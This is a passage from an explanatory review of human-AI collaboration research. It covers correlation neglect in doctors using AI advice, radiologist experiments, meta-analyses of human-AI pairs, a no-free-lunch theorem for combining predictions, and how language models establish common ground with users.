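| Expected loss | Weak AI (τ_A = 0.3) | Stronger AI (τ_A = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| AI alone | 0.769 | 0.500 |
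| Doctor with AI, double-counting | 0.511 | 0.482 |
| Doctor with AI, optimal use | 0.491 | 0.455 |
| What the double-counting doctor expects | 0.435 | 0.333 |

The weak AI provides some new information, and using it optimally would reduce the doctor's loss by 0.009. But double-counting adds 0.020 to her loss, so she does worse than she would have alone, while believing she has improved a good deal. With the stronger AI, optimal use would reduce her loss by 0.045, and double-counting adds 0.027. She does better than she would have alone, but her loss falls by only 0.018, which is 40% of the possible reduction.

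A signal that contains some new information can still make an estimate worse, even for someone who knows the signal's precision. She counts the cues the AI repeats twice and the cues only she has once, so she no longer averages her own evidence properly. She also gives the evidence as a whole too much weight relative to what she knew before the patient walked in, such as how much fluid patients like this one usually have.

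### When the doctor, the pair or the AI does best

Comparing the losses shows which arrangement is best at each level of AI capability. The double-counting doctor does better with the AI than without it when

τ_A > (τ_0 + τ_H)(2λ − 1).

If λ is below 1/2, the right side is negative and every AI helps her, however weak. If most of the AI's cues are repeats, it helps her only above a minimum strength. With the numbers above, that minimum is 0.68, so an AI with a strength of 0.3 hurts her and one with a strength of 1 helps.

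A second threshold marks the point where the AI alone does better than the doctor using it. Amin and colleagues give it as

τ_auto = [τ_H − 2λτ_0 + √((τ_H − 2λτ_0)² + 8λτ_H(τ_0 + τ_H))] / 4λ.

This comes to 1.10 in the example. Between 0.68 and 1.10 the pair is complementary.

Greater overlap squeezes this range from both ends. It raises the strength the AI needs before it can help the doctor and lowers the strength it needs to do better without her. The two thresholds meet when

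λ = 1/2 + τ_H / (2(τ_0 + τ_H)),

which is 0.75 here. At that point an AI exactly as precise as the doctor produces the same loss with her, without her, or if she works alone. Above it, by the time the AI is strong enough to improve her decisions, it would already do better by itself, so no level of capability makes the pair the best choice. The table gives one case of each pattern, with τ_0 and τ_H still equal to 1.

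| Overlap | Doctor alone is best | Pair is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (λ = 0.45) | Never | τ_A up to 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| Intermediate (λ = 0.67) | τ_A up to 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| High (λ = 0.85) | τ_A up to 1 | Never | Above 1 |

The 0.75 cutoff depends on how precise the doctor's evidence is relative to her starting belief. If the evidence were three times as precise as that belief, the cutoff would be 0.875, because overweighting strong evidence does less harm.

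### Experiments on correlation neglect

This harm occurs only when people treat overlapping sources as independent. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people do this even when they know exactly how the sources overlap. Participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, estimated how many items were in an imaginary container and earned more for accurate answers. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent and unbiased estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and three averages, of A with B, A with C and A with D. The second group could work out the original four estimates from these numbers, so both groups had the same information.

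In one task the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, and someone who simply averaged those would answer 9.88. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The true number was 10, so the mistake brought people closer in this task. Over many tasks it doesn't, because it makes estimates depend too heavily on computer A's report. In nine of the ten tasks, the groups' answers differed significantly in the direction expected from double-counting.

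Enke and Zimmermann scored each person from 0 for fully correcting the overlap to 1 for fully ignoring it. Scores clustered near the two ends, so the typical participant either saw the problem or missed it. People with better school grades and higher scores on a reasoning test were less biased. Tripling the payments made participants spend longer on the tasks but had no effect on the bias, which counts against laziness as an explanation.

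The effect recurs across versions of the experiment, but its size varies. In their online appendix, Enke and Zimmermann report that the median score in the main experiment was 0.68 for participants who saw overlapping messages and 0.05 for those who saw the original estimates. With tripled payments, the medians were 0.65 and 0.02. In a version of the overlapping task that let participants start whenever they had finished reading the instructions, the median was only 0.24.

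The evidence is more encouraging for a doctor with one AI, who has only two sources. When Enke and Zimmermann reduced the task to two computers and two messages, the bias disappeared. It returned when they sent four messages built from the same two estimates, even though the arithmetic was no harder. In another version of the full task, participants alternated between overlapping and independent messages, which drew attention to the difference, and the average bias score fell from 0.54 to about 0.29. Participants evidently could do the calculation once they noticed it was needed.

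The two-message task was unusually easy, though, because one of the messages was itself the correct answer. Participants also had a diagram of who had reported what to whom. A doctor using an AI has no such diagram, and her own opinion already blends dozens of observations. Even with only two sources, she may face something much closer to the harder task.

### Radiologists working with an AI

The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues gives direct evidence from professionals. Their AI was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It reported a probability for each of several conditions, using only the X-ray. The 227 radiologists gave their own probabilities on a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2023), the study's registration entry, dates the trial to between January and May 2022,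 so the AI was good for its time but is far from current.

Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers had five experienced chest radiologists assess every case, averaged their probability estimates, and counted a condition as present if the average exceeded 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with that panel. The panel also saw the patients' clinical histories, which CheXpert did not, so the AI was at some disadvantage.

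CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of its predictions and a radiologist's unaided opinion would have been more accurate than 86% of them, so the AI's predictions could have helped. Seeing those predictions moved the radiologists' answers 18.3% closer to the AI's but did not reduce their error on average. Seeing clinical histories reduced it by 4%.

The AI didn't help radiologists on average because its benefits and harms cancelled out. Radiologists did better when the AI confidently predicted that a condition was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure beforehand and hurt those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. Someone who used the advice ideally would never do worse on average for any type of prediction, so these losses show that the radiologists were misusing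 it in some way.

To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues needed the same radiologist's opinion of the same case with and without the AI. In one part of the experiment, 33 radiologists read each of 60 cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case. In another, 35 radiologists read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it. The researchers then fitted an equation for the radiologist's final opinion, in log-odds:

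final opinion = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (own opinion).

An ideal user would have b = d = 1 and would measure the AI's evidence by what it added to her own. The researchers compared this with a version in which she treats the AI's evidence as unrelated to hers. The second version fitted much better, with b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. So the radiologists seem to have both neglected the overlap and given the AI only about a quarter of the weight an independent source would deserve.

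Neglecting overlap can make advice harmful in a way that underweighting alone can't, because it can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. If she only moves too little in the right direction, she still ends up better off than if she hadn't moved at all. Suppose that 20% of patients have pneumonia and the AI puts the probability for this patient at 40%. On its own, that is evidence for pneumonia. But suppose the radiologist has already seen a patch that normally leads the AI to report 70%. Then 40% is lower than she would expect and should make her less confident, but if she treats it as independent support, she will become more confident.

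The researchers estimate that the AI's evidence pointed in opposite directions under the two interpretations in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, the AI's advice increased the radiologists' average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1%, where the theory predicts that even someone who neglects the overlap will benefit, the advice reduced the error by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, where the theory makes no firm prediction, the error rose by 0.032.

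This pattern is the study's best evidence for correlation neglect, because the rival versions of the equation predicted improvement in all three groups. The evidence is still indirect, because the researchers inferred what the radiologists knew from the probabilities they reported. The researchers also had not preregistered this part of the analysis. Results varied widely between individuals, and 48% of the radiologists did better on average with the AI.

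Agarwal and colleagues used the radiologists' actual behavior to calculate who should decide each case of suspected airspace opacity, a cloudy area on the X-ray. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case, because a radiologist's time costs more than the errors she would prevent. If the cost is very high, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists used the predictions ideally, many more cases would go to a radiologist with the AI.

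### How much depends on the assumptions

Unlike the radiologists, the doctor in the model by Amin and colleagues knows how precise the AI is and gives it full weight. Underweighting the AI partly protects against double-counting. If the doctor gives the AI only a fraction b of the weight its precision deserves, the same algebra shows that a very weak AI harms her only when λ exceeds 1 − b/2. This cutoff is 0.5 at full weight, as before, but rises to 0.87 when b is 0.26. At that lower weight, the weak AI in the example reduces her loss to 0.492 instead of raising it to 0.511. Carrying a weight from one model to the other is crude, but the result suggests that the "impairment" region may be much smaller for skeptical users. Persuading doctors to trust an accurate AI more, without teaching them about overlap, could therefore worsen their decisions.

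However, the radiologists did underweight the AI and still gained nothing on average, so the cue model must be missing something. One possible problem is that it uses a single λ for every case, because its Gaussian assumptions make the relationship between the two signals the same whatever the X-ray looks like. Real overlap probably varies. A doctor and an AI may rely on the same obvious patch in one patient and on quite different details in the next, and an average over such cases won't show where the advice does harm.

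The model also allows only one exchange, in which the AI reports a single number. If the doctor could see the AI's cues individually, she could discard the ones she already had. With the stronger AI in the example, her loss would then be 0.429, compared with 0.455 for the best possible use of the AI's average. More conversation can also make things worse. If she asked the same AI twice, got the same answer, and counted it as two independent opinions, her loss would be 0.543, worse than with no AI.

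Holding λ fixed while the AI improves is a stronger assumption. Amin and colleagues justify it by assuming that the AI draws cues at random from the pool available to it. As it collects more, it picks up familiar and unfamiliar cues in a constant ratio, and λ settles at the share of the whole pool that the doctor already has. They accept that this no longer holds if the AI gains access to new kinds of data or if doctors change what they look at. Suppose the hospital connects the AI to the patient's old records and λ drops from 0.67 to 0.4. With τ_A unchanged at 1, the double-counting doctor's loss falls from 0.482 to 0.422, and τ_A has to reach 1.71 instead of 1.10 before the AI does better without her. Random drawing is also doubtful, because an AI that learned the textbook signs first would start with a high λ, which would fall as it added less familiar cues.

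These assumptions matter most for the paper's boldest conclusion, that an improving AI eventually does better alone than with a doctor who never learns to use it properly. This result requires some overlap, because at λ = 0 double-counting is impossible and the pair always does better than the AI alone. The cues available to the AI must also be informative enough. In the example, the AI has to reach a precision of 1.10 to outperform the pair. If all the cues it could ever access added up to a precision of only 1, the doctor's loss with the AI would stay at 0.482 and the AI's own loss at 0.500, however well the AI used those cues. The third of her evidence that the AI lacks, perhaps what she learned by examining the patient, would keep her useful despite her mistakes.

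The assumption that she never learns is harder to judge. Participants in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment traded assets based on overlapping messages. They showed little if any learning, even though they were told the true values and their profits after every round. Doctors work with the same AI for far longer, but they often don't find out whether a diagnosis was right. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether training or experience would help.

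If the doctor learned to use the advice optimally, she would never do worse than the AI alone, but her advantage could still be tiny. At τ_A = 1.4 and λ = 0.67, the AI alone has a loss of 0.417. Adding a doctor who double-counts shared cues would raise the loss to 0.456, while adding one who uses the advice optimally would lower it only to 0.415, because the AI already has 94% of her cues.

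## When human-AI pairs outperform their better member

In the cue model, a doctor who double-counts can still do better with the AI than either would alone, but only if the AI's strength is within a limited range. Researchers have to score the person, the AI and the pair on the same task to find out how often real pairs outperform both members.

### Pooling 106 experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared human-AI combinations with humans alone and AI alone, published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments used different measures, such as accuracy, error and quality, so the researchers converted the results to 370 effect sizes on a common scale, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction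 for small samples.

On average, pairs did worse than their better member, with g = −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). They did better than people alone, with g = 0.64. So the AI usually augmented the people in these experiments, but the average pair was not complementary. (Vaccaro and colleagues call complementarity "human-AI synergy".)

| Experiments | Pair compared with its better member (g) |
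|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | 0.19 |
| Person stronger than AI | 0.46 |
| AI stronger than person | −0.54 |

In creation tasks, participants produced open-ended content instead of choosing from a fixed set of options. Only 34 effect sizes came from these tasks, and the confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, so the true average could be zero. But the difference from decision tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creative work a person can supply the inspiration and leave routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person made the final one.

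AI advice improved people's performance whether the person or the AI was stronger. When the person was stronger, the pair's gain of 0.46 over its better member was the person's own improvement. When the AI was stronger, people improved more, by 0.74, but still performed 0.54 below the AI alone.

One group of researchers in the collection used the same design for several tasks, including two on which the AI was right 73% of the time. People scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI when detecting fake hotel reviews, and 81% alone and 90% with the AI when classifying pictures of birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. But people may also have had less to add on the hotel reviews. Their 55% was little better than chance, so even perfect use of their judgments might not have raised accuracy much above the AI's 73%.

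The comparison is also slightly unfair to the pair. If a person and an AI are equally good, one will still score higher in any given experiment by luck, and the pair then has to beat that lucky score. This lowers the estimate, mostly where the two are closely matched. The collection also leaves out tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone, where working together might matter most. The results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular pairing.

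### Later experiments with generative AI

The losses may have been shrinking by the end of that period. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect among the studies from 2022 and 2023. Those studies mostly predate experiments with chatbots, which one might expect to be better partners than earlier image classifiers and risk scores.

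On average, human-AI pairs have so far not outperformed their better member. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated an earlier meta-analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers, judge whether they qualified and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. As in the earlier analysis, pairs outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) but fell short of their better member (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding eight outlying experiments shrinks the shortfall to −0.20.

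Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come from experiments that also scored the AI alone. Most research on working with generative AI therefore can't show whether a pair was complementary, and the rest may not be typical. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains over people alone. This can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, so the estimate of 0.53 may be too high.

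In the 2026 analysis, AI alone clearly outperformed people in decision tasks, while the two were closer in creation tasks. The earlier difference between these kinds of task may therefore partly reflect whether people or AI performed better alone. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference in 2024, but in the newer experiments they were associated with larger improvements over people alone.

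Division of labour now looks more promising too. In the 2024 collection, only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate sub-tasks in advance, too few to establish an effect. In the newer one, pairs that divided the work did better relative to both people alone (p = 0.005) and the better member (p = 0.031). Partners working on different parts of a problem may duplicate less work and have fewer chances to overrule each other's correct answers, which could explain the result. But the researchers tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways.

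The automation adds some uncertainty. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a second AI agent, built on a different company's model, matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers. They describe their own checks as a sanity check, not a formal reliability study. They also include only peer-reviewed work, so their results lag behind the models now in use.

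Pairs may also do badly in experiments because people have little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Only ten gave any participants such feedback.

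Among studies where the AI explained its answers, pairs fell short of their better member when participants got no feedback (g = −0.31) and tended to exceed it when they did (g = 0.30). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. One plausible reason is that an explanation helps only people who can find out whether such explanations are reliable. However, the figure for explanations with feedback comes from just 24 effect sizes, and its interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. No study randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do.

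### Solo ability and collaborative ability

Pooled averages can't show which people benefit from an AI. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, studied this with data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI assistance. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions she happened to get. In its simplest form,

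P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ is the person's ability and b is the difficulty of the question. When the two are equal, she has a 50% chance of answering correctly. When her ability is one unit higher, her chance is 73%.

Riedl and Weidmann estimate two abilities for each person, θ for working alone and κ for working with an AI, as well as the AI's own ability. According to Riedl and Rosas, a model with both abilities predicted new answers better than one with a single ability per person, scoring 50.9 units higher on a measure of predictive performance, with a standard error of 10.2. This suggests that the two kinds of work draw on partly different skills, so ranking people by how well they solve reasoning problems alone would not give exactly the same order as ranking them by how well they solve them with an AI.

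People gained 29 percentage points with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller and weaker model. The AI helped most on difficult questions. People with high solo ability still did best overall, but those with low ability improved the most. Riedl and Weidmann also found that people who were better at inferring and adapting to others' perspectives, a skill called theory of mind, did better with the AI but no better alone. The quality of the AI's responses also varied with a user's moment-to-moment perspective-taking. This is a correlation, so a habit that goes with perspective-taking, such as writing fuller messages, could be responsible.

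The "synergy" in the paper's title is an improvement over people alone, which is augmentation. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) provides a comparison with the AI alone. In that study, people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with the same two models. The match in models and subjects suggests that Riedl and Weidmann used these data. With GPT-4o, the pairs were less accurate than the AI alone on 57% of questions and more accurate on 15%. With Llama, they were less accurate on 39% and more accurate on 44%. Users therefore had more chances to outperform the weaker model, much as one would expect from the meta-analyses.

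Many failures with GPT-4o, the stronger model, began with the user's message. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a question GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own. GPT-4o gave the user the right answer in only 36% of them. In the rest, it was wrong or gave no clear answer, often because the user had asked a related but different question or left out necessary information.

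### Do the gains show informational synergy?

Riedl and Rosas argue that these results also show synergy in the informational sense. They try to rule out the other three parts of the decomposition in turn, rather than calculating synergy from the answers. Christoph Riedl is an author of both papers, so the second is not an independent assessment of the first.

The AI's unique information can't exceed the total information in its signal. Riedl and Rosas take that total to be about zero on questions the AI could not solve alone, yet users still did better on those questions with the AI than alone (estimated effect 0.80, interval 0.59 to 1.01). Users who gained more on questions the AI could solve also tended to gain more on those it couldn't (correlation 0.80). Riedl and Rosas say that merely copying answers would not produce this pattern.

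Riedl and Rosas argue that redundancy vanishes on questions too hard for people, because it can't exceed the information in the person's own signal. Users went from a wrong answer alone to a right one with the AI on 17–19% of the easiest questions and 31–38% of the hardest. To rule out the person's unique information as the explanation, Riedl and Rosas point out that solo and collaborative ability are distinct, and that users improved even on questions that neither they nor the AI could solve alone. By this argument, any remaining improvement must be synergy.

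A wrong answer can still carry information. Suppose a question has four equally likely options and the AI always picks one of the three wrong ones at random. It scores zero, but its answer rules out one option. This reduces uncertainty about the correct option from 2 bits to 1.58, and if the person has no idea of the answer, all 0.42 bits are unique to the AI. She could use this information only if she knew that the AI fails on such questions, but a wrong answer can help in more ordinary ways. The AI might state the right formula but make an arithmetic mistake, which the person corrects. If she didn't know the formula, she would also have failed alone, so scoring each of them only as right or wrong would miss what each contributed to the correct answer.

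The same problem affects the person's side. A student who narrows four options to two and then picks the wrong one has information about the answer, even though she scores zero. Low scores on hard questions therefore don't show that redundancy is near zero. The switching rates don't show this either. They rise from easy to hard questions partly because people get more of the hard ones wrong on their own, which leaves more wrong answers to switch from.

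ChatBench casts more direct doubt on the argument. Chang and colleagues examined questions that pairs answered correctly but that the AI alone got right in less than 10% of 50 attempts when a researcher's script asked them. The AI had given the user the right answer in 49% of these conversations with GPT-4o and 43% of those with Llama, so it often contributed useful information.

Riedl and Rosas could reply that the AI produced those answers only because of what the user typed, which makes them a joint product. This is convincing in some cases, such as the roughly 10% of conversations in which the AI moved from a wrong or unclear answer to the right one as the exchange went on. But the wording of a prompt can also matter for reasons unrelated to what the user knows. GPT-4o scores about 48% on the high-school mathematics questions when it has to reply with a single letter, and does quite well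 when it can reply freely. If changing the instructions is enough to make a question solvable, then the label "unsolvable" depends on how the AI was tested as well as on what it can do.

People may also have done better because they tried twice. In one of ChatBench's two groups, participants answered each question alone before answering it with the AI. The second attempt gave them more time and another reading, and some would have caught their own mistakes without help. Even someone guessing at random on four-option questions would go from wrong to right on 19% of them, though she would go from right to wrong just as often. Chang and colleagues describe no group that tried twice without the AI. Their other group used the AI from the start, so a second attempt could not explain a gain in that group on the questions the AI fails alone. Riedl and Rosas do not give separate figures for the two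 groups.

This control is especially important because Riedl and Rosas define synergy to include answers that a user already knew but produced only after talking to the AI, since the information was absent from her solo answers. But she might also have produced them on a second attempt alone. A program that replied "are you sure?" to everything would also count as synergistic if it made people read more carefully. Whether such prompting is synergy depends on whether the person's signal is defined as what she knows or what she first wrote down.

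Riedl and Rosas also offer one positive sign of synergy, which is that they found no benefit from AI access for users with no measured theory of mind. The estimate is −0.07, but its interval runs from −0.84 to 0.70, so a sizeable benefit is also possible. The pattern also doesn't distinguish synergy from unique information, because a user who can't explain her question to the AI would gain nothing even if the AI had all the information and she had none.

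The improvement over people alone is well supported, and some of it may well involve synergy. The bounding argument doesn't establish synergy, because right-or-wrong scores are too coarse to measure what either partner contributed. In a footnote, Riedl and Weidmann report that they also calculated a formal decomposition and found positive synergy. That would be better evidence if they recorded what the AI told each user and the result did not depend on one definition of redundancy.

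### A theorem about calibrated partners

A hospital that wants to know in advance whether its doctor and its AI could do better together might test each alone, then adopt a sensible rule for combining their opinions, such as following whichever is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that any such rule will, for some doctor-AI pairs, do worse than the less accurate of the two.

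Peng and colleagues prove a theorem about rules that combine two partners' probabilities into a yes-or-no answer. They assume that each partner's probabilities are calibrated, so that if a doctor gives some patients a 60% chance of pneumonia, 60% of those patients have it. Even then, any fixed rule will sometimes be less accurate than the less accurate partner, unless it essentially always defers to the same partner.

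A hypothetical example shows why. Two hospitals each have 350 patients, and their doctors and AIs always report the chance of pneumonia as either 60% or 10%.

| Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Patients | Sick at Hospital A | Sick at Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| 10% | 60% | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| 60% | 60% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10% | 10% | 270 | 0 | 20 |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. At each hospital, the doctor gives 50 patients a 60% chance of having pneumonia, and 30 of them have it. She gives the other 300 a 10% chance, and 30 of them have it too. The same counts hold for the AI. If each diagnoses pneumonia whenever the probability is above 50%, each is correct for 300 of the 350 patients at each hospital.

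Now both hospitals follow whichever estimate is further from 50%. When the estimates disagree, they use the 10% estimate and call the patient healthy. (Averaging the two gives 35%, which leads to the same diagnosis.) With this rule, Hospital B diagnoses 310 patients correctly, so the pair is complementary, but Hospital A diagnoses only 270 correctly, which is worse than either partner alone.

Hospital A could not have predicted its result from the partners' separate records. Their accuracy and calibration are the same at both hospitals, and so is how often they disagree. The hospitals differ in the outcomes of the patients the partners disagree about. At Hospital A, a patient is sick exactly when the two estimates differ, which is the exclusive-or pattern again, and a hospital that knew this could diagnose all 350 patients correctly. To find out, it needs joint data, meaning cases that include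 the doctor's estimate, the AI's estimate and the true outcome.

An assumption can replace some of these data. If the hospital knew that the doctor's and the AI's errors were unrelated among sick patients and among healthy ones, it could combine their estimates using ordinary probability theory and never do worse on average than with either alone. But this assumes that their evidence doesn't overlap, and if it does, the hospital will double-count the shared part. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies the related problem of how unequal knowledge about the quality of the person's and the AI's information affects what the person can gain from the AI's predictions.

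The theorem allows an exception when a calibrated partner reports a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, because those predictions are never wrong. If the AI makes such predictions, a rule can follow it in those cases and the doctor in the rest without added risk. Peng and colleagues describe this as one partner catching the other's obvious errors. Few real systems can justify that much certainty, though an AI that checks prescriptions for tenfold dosing errors comes close.

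The theorem also concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that averaging two opinions usually fails, and hospitals like A may be rare. It also doesn't cover a doctor who makes the final decision using information beyond the two probabilities. For example, she may notice that the X-ray is blurred or that the AI has misread the patient's age. But she still faces the same difficulty when she and the AI disagree, because knowing how good each of them is overall isn't enough to determine who is right in a particular case.

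### Measuring what the AI could add

With joint data, a researcher can calculate how well the pair could have done. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making*, do this by treating the person's decisions as signals. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees these signals, knows from the joint data how each combination relates to the truth, and always chooses the action with the best expected payoff. If Y is the truth, D the person's decisions and A the AI's predictions, the ideal decision-maker's payoff from any set of signals V is

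R(V) = E[ max over actions a of E[payoff(a, Y) | V] ].

The AI's complementary value to the person is then R(D, A) − R(D), the extra payoff from seeing the AI's predictions in addition to her decisions. This has the same form as the marginal value in Amin and colleagues' model, but it replaces the doctor's private evidence, which nobody can observe, with the decisions she made. Researchers can also reverse the roles to measure what her decisions add to the AI's predictions, or calculate a version for a single case.

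If each correct diagnosis earns one point, an ideal decision-maker with no signals would call everyone healthy and score 290 at each hospital, since 60 patients at each are sick. With the doctor's estimates, the decision-maker would score 300. Adding the AI's estimates would raise the score to 350 at Hospital A and 310 at Hospital B. The AI therefore has a complementary value of 50 points at Hospital A, where following the more confident partner failed, and only 10 at Hospital B, where it worked. An experiment that recorded only the pair's score would make the AI look more valuable at Hospital B.

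The method can thus distinguish between pairs that have nothing to gain by collaborating and pairs that miss a possible gain. This matters for interpreting the meta-analyses. Hullman and colleagues, whom Berger and colleagues cite, argue that in some experiments even an ideal participant could not have worked out the correct response, so a poor score in those experiments is not evidence that people use AI badly.

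Guo and colleagues applied their measures to an existing experiment in which people judged whether videos were deepfakes before and after seeing an AI's prediction. The predictions were much more informative than people's initial judgments. People's judgments became more informative after they saw the predictions, but still left out much of the information the predictions offered. The shortfall lay in how people used the AI, so the remedy would be to help them use it better rather than to build a better detector.

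One way to help people is to show them where the AI uses information that they don't. A common type of explanation, SHAP, divides a prediction among the features of the case according to how much each contributed. It might show a doctor a white patch in the left lung that she has already seen. Guo and colleagues adapted SHAP to divide up the AI's complementary value, so that the explanation highlights the features behind what the AI adds to human decisions. In their experiment, seeing the AI's predictions with these explanations reduced people's errors compared with working unaided, and the reduction was reliably larger than with ordinary SHAP explanations.

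Because the method assumes an ideal decision-maker, it measures what a doctor's decisions reveal, not how well she performs. A doctor who was always wrong would count as perfectly informative, since the ideal decision-maker could reverse her diagnoses. A doctor's decisions may also reveal less than she knows. If she records only "pneumonia" or "healthy", the AI may seem to add doubts she already had, and an explanation based on that measure would only repeat what she knew. Asking her for a probability or recording her reasons would reduce this problem, but it would take many more cases to learn what each combination means.

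## How shared understanding and independent agreement help

Estimates of what an AI could add to a doctor's decisions assume that she understands its output, so she and the AI need common ground. Their agreement can also serve as a check on the diagnosis if they tend to make different mistakes.

### Asking, confirming and repairing

Clark and Brennan use "grounding" to mean establishing that a partner has understood a message. One partner presents something, and the other shows whether they understood it. When the doctor asks what the earlier report of "opacity, 0.8" means, the AI replies that 0.8 is a severity score. She then checks her understanding by asking whether there is a severe opacity on today's film, and the AI corrects her, explaining that the score refers to a film from 2019. Without that correction, she might have treated an infection the patient had years ago.

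Grounding takes effort, so people do only as much as the situation demands. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts air traffic control, where partners may need perfect accuracy, with small talk in a checkout line, where polite engagement is enough. People also try to keep their combined effort low. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) explains that offering a rough description and letting the partner ask about it often takes less effort than composing a perfect one. When two people repeatedly identify odd shapes for each other, their descriptions start out long and shrink to a few words once both have accepted a name.

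Seeing a partner's work can replace some of this talk. Poelitz and colleagues review an experiment on bicycle repair in which pairs in the same place finished about 25% faster than remote pairs, and a video link alone did not make up the difference. A video view of the work is often more useful than one of the partner's face. Similarly, an AI that outlines a suspicious patch on a doctor's screen saves her from asking which patch it refers to.

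### Knowing what a partner knows

Team researchers study a longer-lasting kind of common ground, the shared mental model. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a mental model as a team member's organized information about a situation, which lets her anticipate what will happen next. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of human-AI collaboration, describes a shared mental model as the overlap between the members' individual models. This overlap includes an understanding of the equipment, such as how the AI works, and of the team, such as what the person and the AI are each good at.

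A doctor who knew that her AI processes only today's film could avoid correlation neglect, the mistake of treating overlapping evidence as independent. Shared understanding of where evidence comes from can therefore make overlap in that evidence less dangerous.

Decades of research have linked shared mental models to better performance in human teams, but these models seem harder to build in teams that include an AI. In *AI-teaming*, Schmutz, Outland and colleagues review the research and conclude that adding an AI teammate often reduces coordination, communication and trust. They attribute the frent underperformance of such teams to poor mutual understanding. *Let's Think Together!* reports a study in which three-person teams with one or two AI teammates allocated scarce resources in a simulated emergency. Their shared understanding developed much as it did in all-human teams, and stating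 shared goals explicitly was particularly helpful when AI was involved. Good performance may also improve shared understanding, since a team that works well together has more opportunity to learn how its members think.

### How well language models establish common ground

Users seem to do most of the grounding in real conversations with chatbots. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, used a language model to label each turn in samples from two large collections of these conversations. Users offered or asked for clarification in 6% of their turns, and the chatbots did so in 2% of theirs. Users also asked almost sixteen times as many follow-up questions as the chatbots did. In 45% of their turns, the chatbots instead gave more than the user had reasonably asked for.

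About 18% of users' turns corrected a misunderstanding. The figure was only 3% in a third collection, where a person played the assistant, but the tasks were different, so the comparison is rough. Misunderstandings also tended to follow one another. In one collection, 12% of conversations showed signs of trouble at the start, but after a user signalled trouble, there was a 30% chance that their next turn would too. An early failure may cause later ones, or some requests may be hard to convey.

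Shaikh and colleagues turned 1,740 opening requests from these logs into a benchmark called RIFTS. Models from 2024 and early 2025 responded appropriately to 96% of the requests that needed no question from the assistant, but to only 2% of those that needed one. The test is imperfect because another model labeled which requests needed a question by predicting how the user would react, and its predictions were only modestly better than chance. The researchers reduced this problem by keeping only requests for which the prediction was right.

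Games give a cleaner comparison. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), partners took turns describing tangrams, ambiguous figures made from simple geometric shapes. The other partner tried to pick the right figure from a grid, and both then learned which one was meant. Each of ten figures came up five times, so pairs could settle on names.

| Pair | Accuracy in first ten turns | Accuracy in last ten turns | Words per description at the end |
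|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% | About 30 |

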